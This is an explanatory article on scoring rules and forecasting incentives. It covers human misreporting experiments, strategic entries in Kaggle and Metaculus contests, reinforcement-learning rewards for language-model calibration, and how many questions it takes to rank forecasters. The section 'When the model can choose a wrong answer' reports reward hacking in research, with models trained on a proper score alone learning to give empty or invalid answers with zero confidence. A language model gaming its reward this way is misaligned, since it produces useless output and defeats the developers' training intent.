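Seeing the exact incentives nearly doubled the rate of wrong reports. The wrong reports were off by about 17 percentage points on average and tended to err towards 50%. Another group started without this information but learned after each round what chance of winning its reports had earned. Its rate of wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

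A cautious report looks attractive. If the chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% instead lowers a participant's chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. She has to weight those changes by 80% and 20% to see that she loses one percentage point overall. With an $8 prize, that point is worth 8 cents, or about half a cent after allowing for the 1-in-15 chance that this report counts. One participant explained staying at 50% because "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

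The calculator helped, so part of the problem was arithmetic, but many participants still chose a wrong report even when they could look up the best one. Participants who were more risk-averse in a separate test were no more likely to misreport. In another treatment, people chose between the same pairs of chances without any mention of reporting a belief, and most still did not choose the pair that gave them the best overall chance. The researchers also tested the cash version of the rule online, with 60 participants per group. When the chance was not 50%, showing the incentives raised the error rate from 25.6% to 39.2%.

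These errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition with 142 students in California. The students added numbers and estimated their chance of ranking first in a group of four. When they weren't given the payment details, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

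Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias towards 50%. This makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but it cannot show whether other participants would behave the same way. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude in a review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs all discourage truthful reports.

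The results do not show that people report honestly because a rule is proper. The group that did best did not know the rule, so its members could not have been responding to it. They may have trusted the assurance in their instructions or given the obvious answer. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same assurance to people they scored with an improper rule, which would mean deceiving them.

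Half a cent is also very little to lose, and a forecaster competing for thousands of dollars might choose her report more carefully. But some tournament mechanisms offer even weaker incentives. In the ELF lottery described earlier, a forecaster in a field of 100 who reports 70% instead of 80% lowers her chance of the prize by only a hundredth of a percentage point. People who misreport when it lowers their chance of winning by a full percentage point may not respond to a strict incentive that small.

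### Why a reward for correct answers does not produce honest confidence

Researchers also use scoring rules to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a question, a program gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with higher rewards. Researchers don't have to explain the rule to the model. The model also gets no prize for finishing first, so these experiments don't test the contest incentives described in the previous section.

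Developers commonly train language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake, so guessing is always worthwhile. The reward does not depend on any confidence level the model states, so training does nothing to make that confidence accurate.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward is

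*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the best confidence to state is *p*, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being correct.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often be unsure. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

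| Training | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets of questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness gave nearly all its answers a confidence above 90%, although it was right 63% of the time. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated this calibration error on questions similar to the training set, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error, but the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, averaging 21 percentage points. The benefit was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose error on similar questions fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

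Most of the Brier-trained model's improvement came from the reward, though writing out its doubts before stating its confidence also helped. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to write out its doubts too, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model's error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when they stopped it from writing out its doubts.

The experiment also tested an ad hoc scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Under this scheme the model should answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right, so the best response is the same at 60% as at 95%. The calibration error was 0.31, only slightly lower than with the correctness reward.

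### When the model can choose a wrong answer

Training a model on a proper score alone can produce useless answers. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier term, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which earned a perfect Brier score with 0% accuracy. As an earlier section noted, any strictly proper rule gives a forecaster a reason to interfere with the event if she can. A model that chooses its own answer can always do so by making sure the answer is wrong.

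The correctness reward prevents this only if it is large enough to outweigh the gain from being certain. With the Brier term, a reward of 1 is enough. With the log score in its place, the expected reward for an honest answer is

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is negative unless *p* is above about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so it is the better choice for any harder question. No fixed correctness reward removes the problem completely, because the log score's penalties have no limit.

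Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the model predicted the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model trained with the log term gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier term was right 34% of the time. The log term didn't cause this failure on the paragraph questions, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier term. Training doesn't always find the behaviour that earns the most reward under the formula.

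### Five proper rules as training rewards

A model that forecasts world events cannot choose the outcome, so a proper score can be its whole reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five such rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Three were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two came from a family that weights the decisions a forecast might inform, as in the earlier example of people offered a contract at different prices. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to probabilities around 50%.

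The researchers built 8,041 yes/no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether the US government would suspend its tariffs on Indian imports by a certain date. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 of them and kept 965 for testing. The model saw only summaries of news published before the forecast date. It made eight forecasts for each training question, and the training compared each forecast's reward with the average reward for the eight. All five versions of the model were trained on the same questions, with the same settings and number of steps.

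| Reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Ranking of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

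The last column gives the chance that the model assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not. About 28% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28% would have had a Brier score of 0.204. All five rewards improved the model's Brier score and calibration, and the trained versions gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one. Apart from Beta(8,8), the rewards produced very similar Brier scores.

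Some of these differences mean little, because they changed when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training. They trained the log and Brier versions three more times each, with different random starting conditions. The log versions now had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 compared with 0.1662, and the two rewards tied exactly on ranking. The log versions still had better average calibration, and all three beat all three Brier versions on the log score. If the choice of reward made no difference, every run in one set would beat every run in the other about one time in ten. The other three rewards had only one run each, so their order in the table could be due to chance.

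The two rewards may lead to different kinds of error even when the total error is similar. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the error into bias (probabilities too high or too low overall), noise (variation unrelated to what happens) and lack of information about which events will happen. Across the three repeated runs, they estimated that the Brier versions gained about 2.5% of the Brier score through better information but lost 2.3% through noise and 1.2% through bias. Averaging several forecasts cancels some noise, so a forecaster who plans to do this might prefer the Brier reward.

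The rules have the same ideal optimum, but they differ in how much they reward the same improvement at different probabilities. If the event happens, raising a forecast from 5% to 15% improves the log score by 1.10, while raising it from 45% to 55% improves the score by 0.20, less than a fifth as much. For the Brier score, the improvements are 0.18 and 0.10. Under Beta(8,8) the pattern reverses, and the improvement from 45% to 55% is about 290 times the improvement from 5% to 15%. The model therefore gets almost no training signal at low probabilities under Beta(8,8), which may explain its poor calibration on questions where most events do not happen.

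These differences might disappear with unlimited data and training, but the researchers stopped after 200 steps. They also used the same settings for every reward, and some rules might have done better with settings chosen for them. Three of the five researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions. Another team would need to repeat the comparison with other questions and models before anyone relied on the ranking.

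### Learning from outcomes or from market prices

A proper reward is highest on average for a forecast of the true probability, but a single outcome is weak evidence of that probability. If an event has a 40% chance, a forecast of 60% scores better than a forecast of 40% whenever the event happens, so the worse forecast earns the higher reward on about four in ten such questions.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, measured this effect using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of a small model received a reward based on its squared distance from the correct answer. For another version, Levy replaced each correct answer with 100 or 0 at random, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100. After 512 problems, the version trained on exact answers was right about 75% of the time and the version trained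 on random outcomes about 65%. A model rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly reached about 67%, so training on random outcomes was no better than rewarding format alone.

Levy had the same difficulty with real questions, where models trained on outcomes ended up giving 50% to everything. Levy then rewarded models instead for matching prices on the 512 busiest questions on Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42 on a log score measured against the market's probability, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored −0.62. But this reward favours copying the market even when the market is wrong, and the test also used market prices, so the result does not show that the model could predict events better than Claude.

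In a note added later, Levy says that a choice in the training method weakens the results on outcomes. The method divided each reward by the spread of the rewards for the same question. That spread depends on what happens, which distorts both the Brier score and the skill score. Suppose the model produces forecasts of 10% and 30%. Under the Brier score, 30% is better by 0.32 if the event happens and worse by 0.08 if it does not, so 30% gets the higher average reward if the event's true chance is above 20%. Dividing by the spread makes the two differences equal in size, so 30% gets the higher average reward only if the chance is above 50%. The model therefore learns to say 10% when the true chance is 30%.

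That flaw pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, so it does not explain why Levy's models settled on 50%. Turtel and colleagues left out the division and trained successfully on outcomes, but they also used a far larger model and more questions, and any of these changes could explain their success.

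## Signs of strategic forecasting in real tournaments

Organisers cannot see what forecasters believe, so they can rarely prove that someone misreported. The best evidence is a forecaster's own account. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, gave one after winning Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest.

Entrants in that contest gave a probability for every possible pairing of teams. *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit* (Arfa and Femiano, 2015) describes the scoring rule, which was the log score. That rule is proper, but Landgraf was aiming for a prize, which required a top-five finish. In an interview reproduced on the blog *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he said that he "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

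He built one model of the games and another of what his rivals would submit, based on entries from 2015. He then simulated the games and the rival entries 10,000 times and chose the probabilities that put him in the top five most often. He estimated that his honest probabilities had a 15% chance of finishing in the top five and the ones he submitted had a 25% chance.

Part of that gain came from a rule that let each person submit two entries. An entrant who thinks a game is a coin toss can give one team 100% in her first entry and the other team 100% in her second. One entry is ruined, but the other is certain to score perfectly on that game, while an honest 50% scores −0.69. Landgraf compared one honest entry with two optimised ones, so his figures do not show how much he gained from distortion alone. Submitting two entries is not in itself a sign of gaming, since people may want to try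 two models. *Building an NCAA men's basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014) reports that the winners of the 2014 contest also submitted two.

One win is weak evidence that the strategy works. Landgraf's employer, Battelle, reports in *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* that he beat more than 440 competitors, and he himself estimated that he had a 75% chance of missing the top five. But his account does show that a skilled entrant deliberately submitted probabilities he did not believe. Witkowski and colleagues add that predicting rivals takes effort that such an entrant could have put into predicting the games. Kaggle's later switch to the Brier score would not remove the incentive to misreport.

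### Impatient forecasters

Forecasters may also misreport because they want their points soon. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, a site for questions about technology and security. The question was whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook between January 2021 and January 2025. He wrote that he would get a lot of points if the answer was "yes", but the question could only resolve as "no" several years later, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

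Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, worked out how this kind of impatience affects forecasts. In their example, Alice has won the first match of a best-of-three series against Bob, and a forecaster must give the probability that she wins the series. Alice could win the series in the second match, but Bob cannot win it before the third, so a high forecast can be rewarded sooner than a low one.

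Suppose the forecaster receives her score as soon as the series is decided, and values a point after the second match 1 + *r* times as much as a point after the third. If she believes Alice will win with probability *p*, and will win early with probability *e*, her best report is

*q* = (*p* + *er*) / (1 + *er*)

If each match is a coin toss, *p* is 75% and *e* is 50%. A forecaster who values the earlier points 10% more should report 76%, and one who values them 50% more should report 80%. If the question is whether Bob will win, the distortion reverses, and the second forecaster should report 20% although she believes 25%.

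A weight that depends on the outcome causes this problem, as it does the flaw in time-averaged scores. Here the weight comes from the forecaster's preferences rather than the organiser's formula, so the problem can arise under any proper rule.

Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for forecasts of when something will happen, scored with the CRPS. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely at any moment in the coming year, and a reward at the end of the year is worth half as much to her as one now. She should report a 59% chance that it happens in the first six months, even though she believes the chance is 50%. An infinitely impatient forecaster should put all her probability on the earliest possible moment.

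### Forecasts on Metaculus

To test the theory, Hoga and Lehmann analysed 2,005 yes/no questions that Metaculus had posted between 2015 and August 2024. They sorted the questions by hand:

- 775 had a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election.
- 798 could resolve early only as "yes", such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term.
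- 197 could resolve early only as "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 football World Cup.
- 235 were ambiguous or could resolve early either way.

Metaculus awards its points soon after a question resolves, so impatient forecasters would be expected to give probabilities that are too high on the 798 early-"yes" questions, but should have no reason to do so on the fixed-date ones. The main analysis compared these two groups of questions, using 215,581 forecasts by 202 people who had each forecast at least 40 questions of both kinds.

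Across the whole range, forecasts on fixed-date questions were close to the actual frequencies, while forecasts on early-"yes" questions were generally too high. For example, events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions but only 17.1% of the time on early-"yes" questions.

The two groups of questions also differ in topic. Elections accounted for 25% of the forecasts on fixed-date questions but only 3% of those on early-"yes" questions, which were more often about technology, business or geopolitics. Hoga and Lehmann therefore reweighted the forecasts so that both groups had a similar mix of topics. They also compared each forecaster's records on the two kinds of question, in case the two kinds attracted different people.

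For each forecaster, they fitted a straight line relating the forecast to how often the events happened, with a separate line for each kind of question. After both controls, the average lines were

fixed date: frequency = −0.051 + 1.067 × forecast

early "yes": frequency = −0.041 + 0.938 × forecast

The difference in slope is 0.129, with a standard error of 0.012. It was 0.095 without the controls and 0.131 with only the comparison within forecasters. The lines imply the following forecasts for events that happen equally often:

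| How often the events happen | Forecast on fixed-date questions | Forecast on early-"yes" questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |

The second line implies a forecast of just over 100% at a frequency of 90%, so a straight line describes the highest forecasts poorly. Hoga and Lehmann calculate that making the early-"yes" forecasts as well calibrated as the others would improve their Brier score by at least 3.5%.

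The evidence is weaker than the small standard error suggests. The analysis treats the 202 forecasters' results as independent, but the forecasters answered many of the same questions. If a few popular events unexpectedly failed to happen, many forecasters would look overconfident at once. Hoga and Lehmann repeated the analysis with only one forecast per person on each question and found nearly the same gap, but this does not solve the problem of shared outcomes.

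A rough check is to count each question once. At a typical forecast of 37%, the two lines are about 4 percentage points apart. With around 800 questions in each group and an average Brier score of about 0.13, that gap has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so it is about two standard errors from zero, compared with ten in the published analysis.

### Impatience or overestimating change

Even if the gap is real, impatience may not be the cause. An early-"yes" question is usually about whether something will change before a deadline, and people may overestimate how often things change. Metaculus warns its own forecasting bots about this by telling them in a prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

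Hoga and Lehmann respond by pointing to the 197 questions that could resolve early only as "no". If impatience is the cause, forecasts on these questions should be too low, and on average they were, though the pattern was less clear. They argue that a cognitive bias would be unlikely to change direction depending on which answer could come early.

That argument counts against a bias towards answering "yes", but not against a tendency to overestimate change. Germany can also be eliminated from the World Cup at any time before the final. A forecaster who overestimates the chance of such events will give Germany too low a chance of winning, even if she is perfectly patient. Most of these questions were about sports and other competitions, and there were too few of them for the full analysis.

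The size of the gap is another reason to doubt that impatience explains all of it. A forecaster would have to value points earned when the event happens about 17% more than points earned at the deadline to move a forecast from 33% to 36%, as in the second row of the table, and about 59% more to move it from 70% to 79%. Half the forecasts looked no more than 118 days ahead. To value points that differently over 118 days, she would have to treat a point as losing between 38% and 76% of its value per year of waiting.

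Some people may be that impatient for points on a website. But Hoga and Lehmann believe forecasters distort their reports much less than would be best for them, because people like to be honest and may not have noticed the incentive. If so, forecasters would have to be even more impatient to produce the gap.

Hoga and Lehmann recommend a controlled experiment, which could settle the question by randomly assigning people to receive their points either when the event happens or at the deadline. Impatience should distort forecasts only in the first group, while a tendency to overestimate change should affect both. Metaculus's existing data might also help. Hoga and Lehmann note that its tournaments pay cash prizes at a fixed time, which should reduce the effect of impatience. An equally large gap in those tournaments would favour the explanation that people overestimate change.

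The same uncertainty affects an example that Sempere and Lawsen took from Good Judgment Open, where the flaw in time-averaged scores gives people another reason to exaggerate early. The question was whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. Sempere and Lawsen judged the crowd's early probabilities too high by comparing them with Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a change from how long things have stayed the same. Prayut had been in office for 2,346 days and the question had about 182 days to run, so the rule gives a chance of about 7%.

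That is a very low standard of comparison, because large protests were demanding his resignation at the time. A single question also cannot show whether a crowd was badly calibrated. Sempere and Lawsen do not think the forecasters were consciously exploiting the scoring rule. People may instead pick up habits that earn good scores without knowing why they work.

### Four possible remedies

Hoga and Lehmann consider four ways to deal with impatience:

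1. **Pay more for later results.** If a forecaster values points 10% less after a year, the organiser could award 10% or so more points for waiting. This requires knowing how impatient each forecaster is, and it makes the scores harder to understand.
2. **Fix the date.** The organiser could ask whether China will have invaded Taiwan by 1 January and award no points until then, even if an invasion comes earlier. Forecasters may lose interest if the date is far away. They may also still gain a reputation as soon as the event happens.
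3. **Remove the rewards.** Without scores or prizes there is nothing to be impatient for, but the organiser loses a way to encourage accuracy. Reputation would remain a reward.
4. **Correct the forecasts afterwards.** The organiser could lower the forecasts on early-"yes" questions by the average exaggeration. This requires a good estimate of how much people exaggerate, which may vary between questions.

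They prefer fixing the date because it is simpler, but conclude that rewarding honest forecasts of such events is "inherently challenging". Based on the theory, they expect larger distortions in long-term forecasts, but they could not test this because their data contain few such forecasts. They suggest that impatience may partly explain why forecasts of technological milestones tend to be too optimistic.

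If the real cause is that people overestimate change, fixing the date would still make forecasts easier to compare, but their probabilities would remain too high. A correction based on past calibration would reduce the error whatever its cause, as long as new questions resembled the old ones.

### Keeping information from rivals

A forecaster can report her beliefs honestly and still act strategically by keeping her reasons to herself. When scores or prizes depend on beating others, a useful comment helps her rivals. Over time, people who share what they know may fall behind those who only read the comments.

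Sempere and Lawsen looked at how often the ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters commented on questions they had forecast. One commented on 60% of them, but the median was 9%, and two commented on fewer than 2%. Most forecasts on Good Judgment Open also had a blank comment. These figures are weak evidence of strategy because forecasters may skip comments to save time, and we don't know how often the same people would comment without competition.

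One of the top ten did give a strategic reason for commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. He said it was "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share". In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant after a poor first round.

Spreading false information could do more harm than withholding information. Sempere and Lawsen describe a case from the betting site PredictIt. In 2017 an unknown polling firm, Delphi Analytica, released a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. The price of a bet on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70 by the end of the day. The poll appears to have been fake, though its creators may have wanted attention more than profit. Sempere and Lawsen did not consider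 false information an urgent problem for forecasting tournaments, but thought it could become one if tournaments grew.

Organisers can pay forecasters to share their information and reasoning. When Metaculus launched the Metaculus Cup, it set aside part of the $5,000 prize fund for the ten best comments. A comment can win even if it points towards the wrong answer, as long as the reasoning is good. However, the person with the most valuable information may still earn more by keeping it secret.

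### AI systems in public tournaments

The Metaculus Cup runs three times a year. Each contest lasts four months, adds about four questions a week and uses time-averaged scores. Metaculus enters its own bots, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports where some of them placed. One finished 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn. Another finished 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026.

Bots built by outside developers have done better. One from Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, according to Telling the Future. In the summer Cup, AI systems took first, second and fifth places. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winner and told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total.

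Neither account describes a bot that adjusted its forecasts to improve its rank. Only human entrants received cash prizes, so the AI developers had no prize money to gamble for. But a high rank is good publicity for companies that sell forecasts, and a developer who cares only about coming first has the same reason to gamble as Landgraf did. Liang's bot was leading a separate contest for AI systems at the time, which would be unlikely if it had won the Cup through one lucky gamble.

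Metaculus's contests for bots offer more money. The spring 2026 round had a $50,000 prize pool and used Peer scores based only on the forecasts standing when each question closed. This avoids the distortions caused by averaging over time, but the squared prize rule still gives entrants some reason to move away from the crowd. GreeneiBot2 won with an average of 19 Peer points per question. Its developer's public description includes searching news, using several language models and averaging repeated forecasts, but no step for modelling rivals.

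Duplicate entries were common in that contest. Of the 173 bots, 62 belonged to Metaculus, which gave its bots the same prompt to compare their language models. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, eleven of its bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools, and had similar scores. Metaculus's bots could not win prizes, but their forecasts counted towards the average used to score every other bot.

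Adding duplicate bots to the field cannot change the order of two bots that answer the same questions, because it changes both scores by the same amount. It can change the order if one bot skips more questions, since a skipped question always scores zero. Preseen-Chestnut came fifth with 4,162 points from about 228 questions, just ahead of cassi with 4,093 points from about 289. If Metaculus's bots were, on average, 2.5 points per question better than the field as a whole, then without them every other bot would have scored about 1.4 points more per question, and cassi would have come fifth because it answered more questions. The top four bots all answered at least 288 of the 297 questions, so the duplicates are very unlikely to have changed their order.

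A developer can also benefit from entering more than one bot. With several equally good bots, the developer has a better chance of finishing first than with only one. Two good bots can also collect two shares of the prize pool, unless the rules prevent it. Preseen's two bots came second and fifth in the spring contest, with average scores of 18.25 and 18.26 points. The scores would probably have differed more if Preseen had used the bots to gamble in opposite directions.

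## How many questions it takes to tell skill from luck

Under a proper rule, honest probabilities have the best expected score, but a tournament ranks people by the scores they actually get. Suppose two people forecast 20 unrelated events, each of which has a 70% chance of happening. One says 70% every time and the other says 80%. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score if more than 15 events happen, which has a 24% chance. The two tie if exactly 15 happen, which has an 18% chance. The forecaster with the right probabilities therefore wins only 58% of the time.

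Saying 80% instead of 70% lowers the penalty by 0.05 if the event happens and raises it by 0.15 if it does not. If the true probability is 70%, the forecaster who says 70% gains an average of 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01 per question over the one who says 80%. The standard deviation of the difference between their penalties on one question is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is about nine times the average gain.

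Averaging over *n* questions divides that standard deviation by √*n*. Researchers usually want a test that finds a difference between equally good forecasters no more than 5% of the time (the 5% level) and detects a real difference 80% of the time (80% power). For that, the expected gap must be 2.8 times the standard deviation of the average, which requires

*n* = (2.8 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 660 questions

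If one forecaster is exactly right and the other is off by *d* on every question, the expected gap between their scores is *d*², but the gap's standard deviation is proportional to *d*. Halving the error therefore quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. In this example, detecting an error of 20 percentage points takes about 165 questions, and detecting one of 5 points takes about 2,600.

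Tournaments rarely have that many questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the Metaculus Cup has about 50 questions a season, and every such contest involves "a heavy dose of luck". Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated contests between a perfect forecaster and less accurate ones, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions, a standard test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

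MacKay won a contest of this kind in the mathematics department at York, on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He beat second place by 0.002 in average Brier score. He shows that if two people's probabilities typically differ by 10 percentage points, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores is at most 0.1/√*n*, or 0.01 over 100 questions. He therefore suggests that a winner ahead by 0.02, or two standard deviations, is almost certainly the better forecaster. Two equally good forecasters would finish at least 0.002 apart more than four times in five, and MacKay concluded that he had probably been lucky. He thought the top 15 to 20 entrants could be ranked only to within three to five places.

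Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, do a similar calculation for AI agents that try to forecast more accurately than Polymarket prices. They assume that an agent's forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points and that the events have probabilities close to 50%.

| Agent's average advantage over the market (Brier score) | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
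| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

These numbers come from a one-sided test, which can detect only an advantage. The two-sided test used above would need about 27% more predictions. An agent that moved 15 points away from the price and was exactly right every time would gain 0.0225 per question, so an advantage of 0.02 is very good. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov advise against ranking agents on fewer than 140 predictions, but by their formula, 140 predictions can detect only an advantage of about 0.03 or more. In their simulated leaderboard, the three best agents were ahead of the market by 0.003 to 0.005 after 350 predictions, and none of those leads was statistically significant.

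### Why the best forecaster may not win

With many entrants, luck matters even more. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant had a typical error, such as 10 percentage points, and on each question reported the true probability plus or minus that amount at random. In contests between two people, the more accurate one usually won. A contestant with a 10-point error beat one with a 15-point error 78% of the time and one with a 20-point error 92% of the time.

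Aldous then modeled a tournament with 300 contestants, whose errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The most likely winner ranked around 100th in true skill, and the very best forecasters never won. Contestants in this model don't exaggerate their forecasts on purpose, though some entrants in winner-take-all contests do.

The best forecasters lose because they make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same scores, so none of them can be far ahead. Less accurate forecasters' predictions vary more. Most of these forecasters score worse, but among a hundred of them, a few will, by luck, have erred toward what actually happened on most of the questions.

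A perfect forecaster of 100 coin tosses says 50% on each and has a total penalty of exactly 25. A rival who says 40% or 60% at random expects a penalty of 26, with a standard deviation of 1, and has a 14% chance of beating her. If she faces 20 such rivals, the chance that none of them beats her is only 5%. That chance rises to two-thirds with 400 tosses and to about 99% with 1,000.

More questions help less when some forecasters are nearly as good as the best one. A rough calculation with Aldous's model suggests that with 400 questions, the most likely winner would rank around 45th in true skill. It would take about 5,000 questions to bring the most likely winner into the top ten.

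The paradox depends on the best forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 5 to 15 points, the better forecasters became more likely to win, although wins were still spread widely across the field. He also points out that his contestants make independent errors, while real forecasters see the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a large field has fewer separate chances to produce a lucky winner.

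There is also evidence that real tournaments find skill. The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters from the top 2% of performers each year, and they stayed accurate over hundreds of later questions. The project also put them in elite teams, which may explain part of their success. Selecting a group is still safer than relying on one winner, because the result depends less on any one person's luck.

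A similar problem arises when researchers test many forecasters and report the ones that pass. Metaculus compares this to tossing 100 fair coins five times each: about three of them will land heads every time. It planned to avoid the problem in its first contest between bots and professional forecasters, in 2024, by choosing a team of bots based on questions the professionals had not answered. It would then compare that team with the professionals only once, on the questions the professionals had answered.

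In the spring 2026 contest for bots, the top ten had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9 Peer points, and Metaculus reports confidence intervals for them that are about 8.5 points wide on average. Intervals of that width around the first and tenth scores would overlap, since the winner's would reach down to 14.7 and the tenth bot's would reach up to 17.5.

### Questions that share the same luck

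All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. If every pair of questions has the same correlation *r*, then *n* questions carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large when the terms are correlated. Fifty questions with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about five.

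| Correlation | 50 questions are worth | 200 questions are worth | 1,000 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 67 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The effective number of questions can never exceed 1/*r*. If the correlation *r* is 0.2, the organiser can never have the equivalent of more than five independent questions, however many she adds, and separating the forecasters who say 70% and 80% takes 660. The worse of those two forecasters would win about 22% of the time over 50 independent questions, and roughly 40% of the time over 50 questions with a correlation of 0.2.

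The number of questions needed depends on how correlated the gaps between the two forecasters' scores are from question to question. If Ann gives a higher probability than Beth on every question, their score gaps are as correlated as the outcomes. If Ann is higher on half the questions and lower by similar amounts on the other half, most of the shared luck cancels.

Questions about AI are often close to the bad case. An organiser might ask whether the best scores on a mathematics test, a coding test and a test of computer use will each pass some level by December. One strong new model could produce a "yes" on all three. People who disagree about AI also tend to disagree about the overall pace of progress, so the same person gives the higher probability nearly every time. The optimist will therefore look skilful after a fast year and the sceptic after a slow one, however many benchmarks the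 organiser included. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, but even 0.05 would limit such a tournament to the equivalent of 20 independent questions.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives a small model of the problem. A hidden fair coin decides whether every later toss has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Before anyone knows the hidden result, the right forecast for each toss is 50%, which earns a log score of −0.69. Someone who always says two-thirds averages −0.64 if the later tosses favour heads and −0.87 if they favour tails. Someone who always says one-third has the opposite results. With enough tosses, one of these two bold forecasters will almost certainly beat the one who says 50%. Any two tosses have a correlation of 1/9, so no number of them is worth more than nine independent questions.

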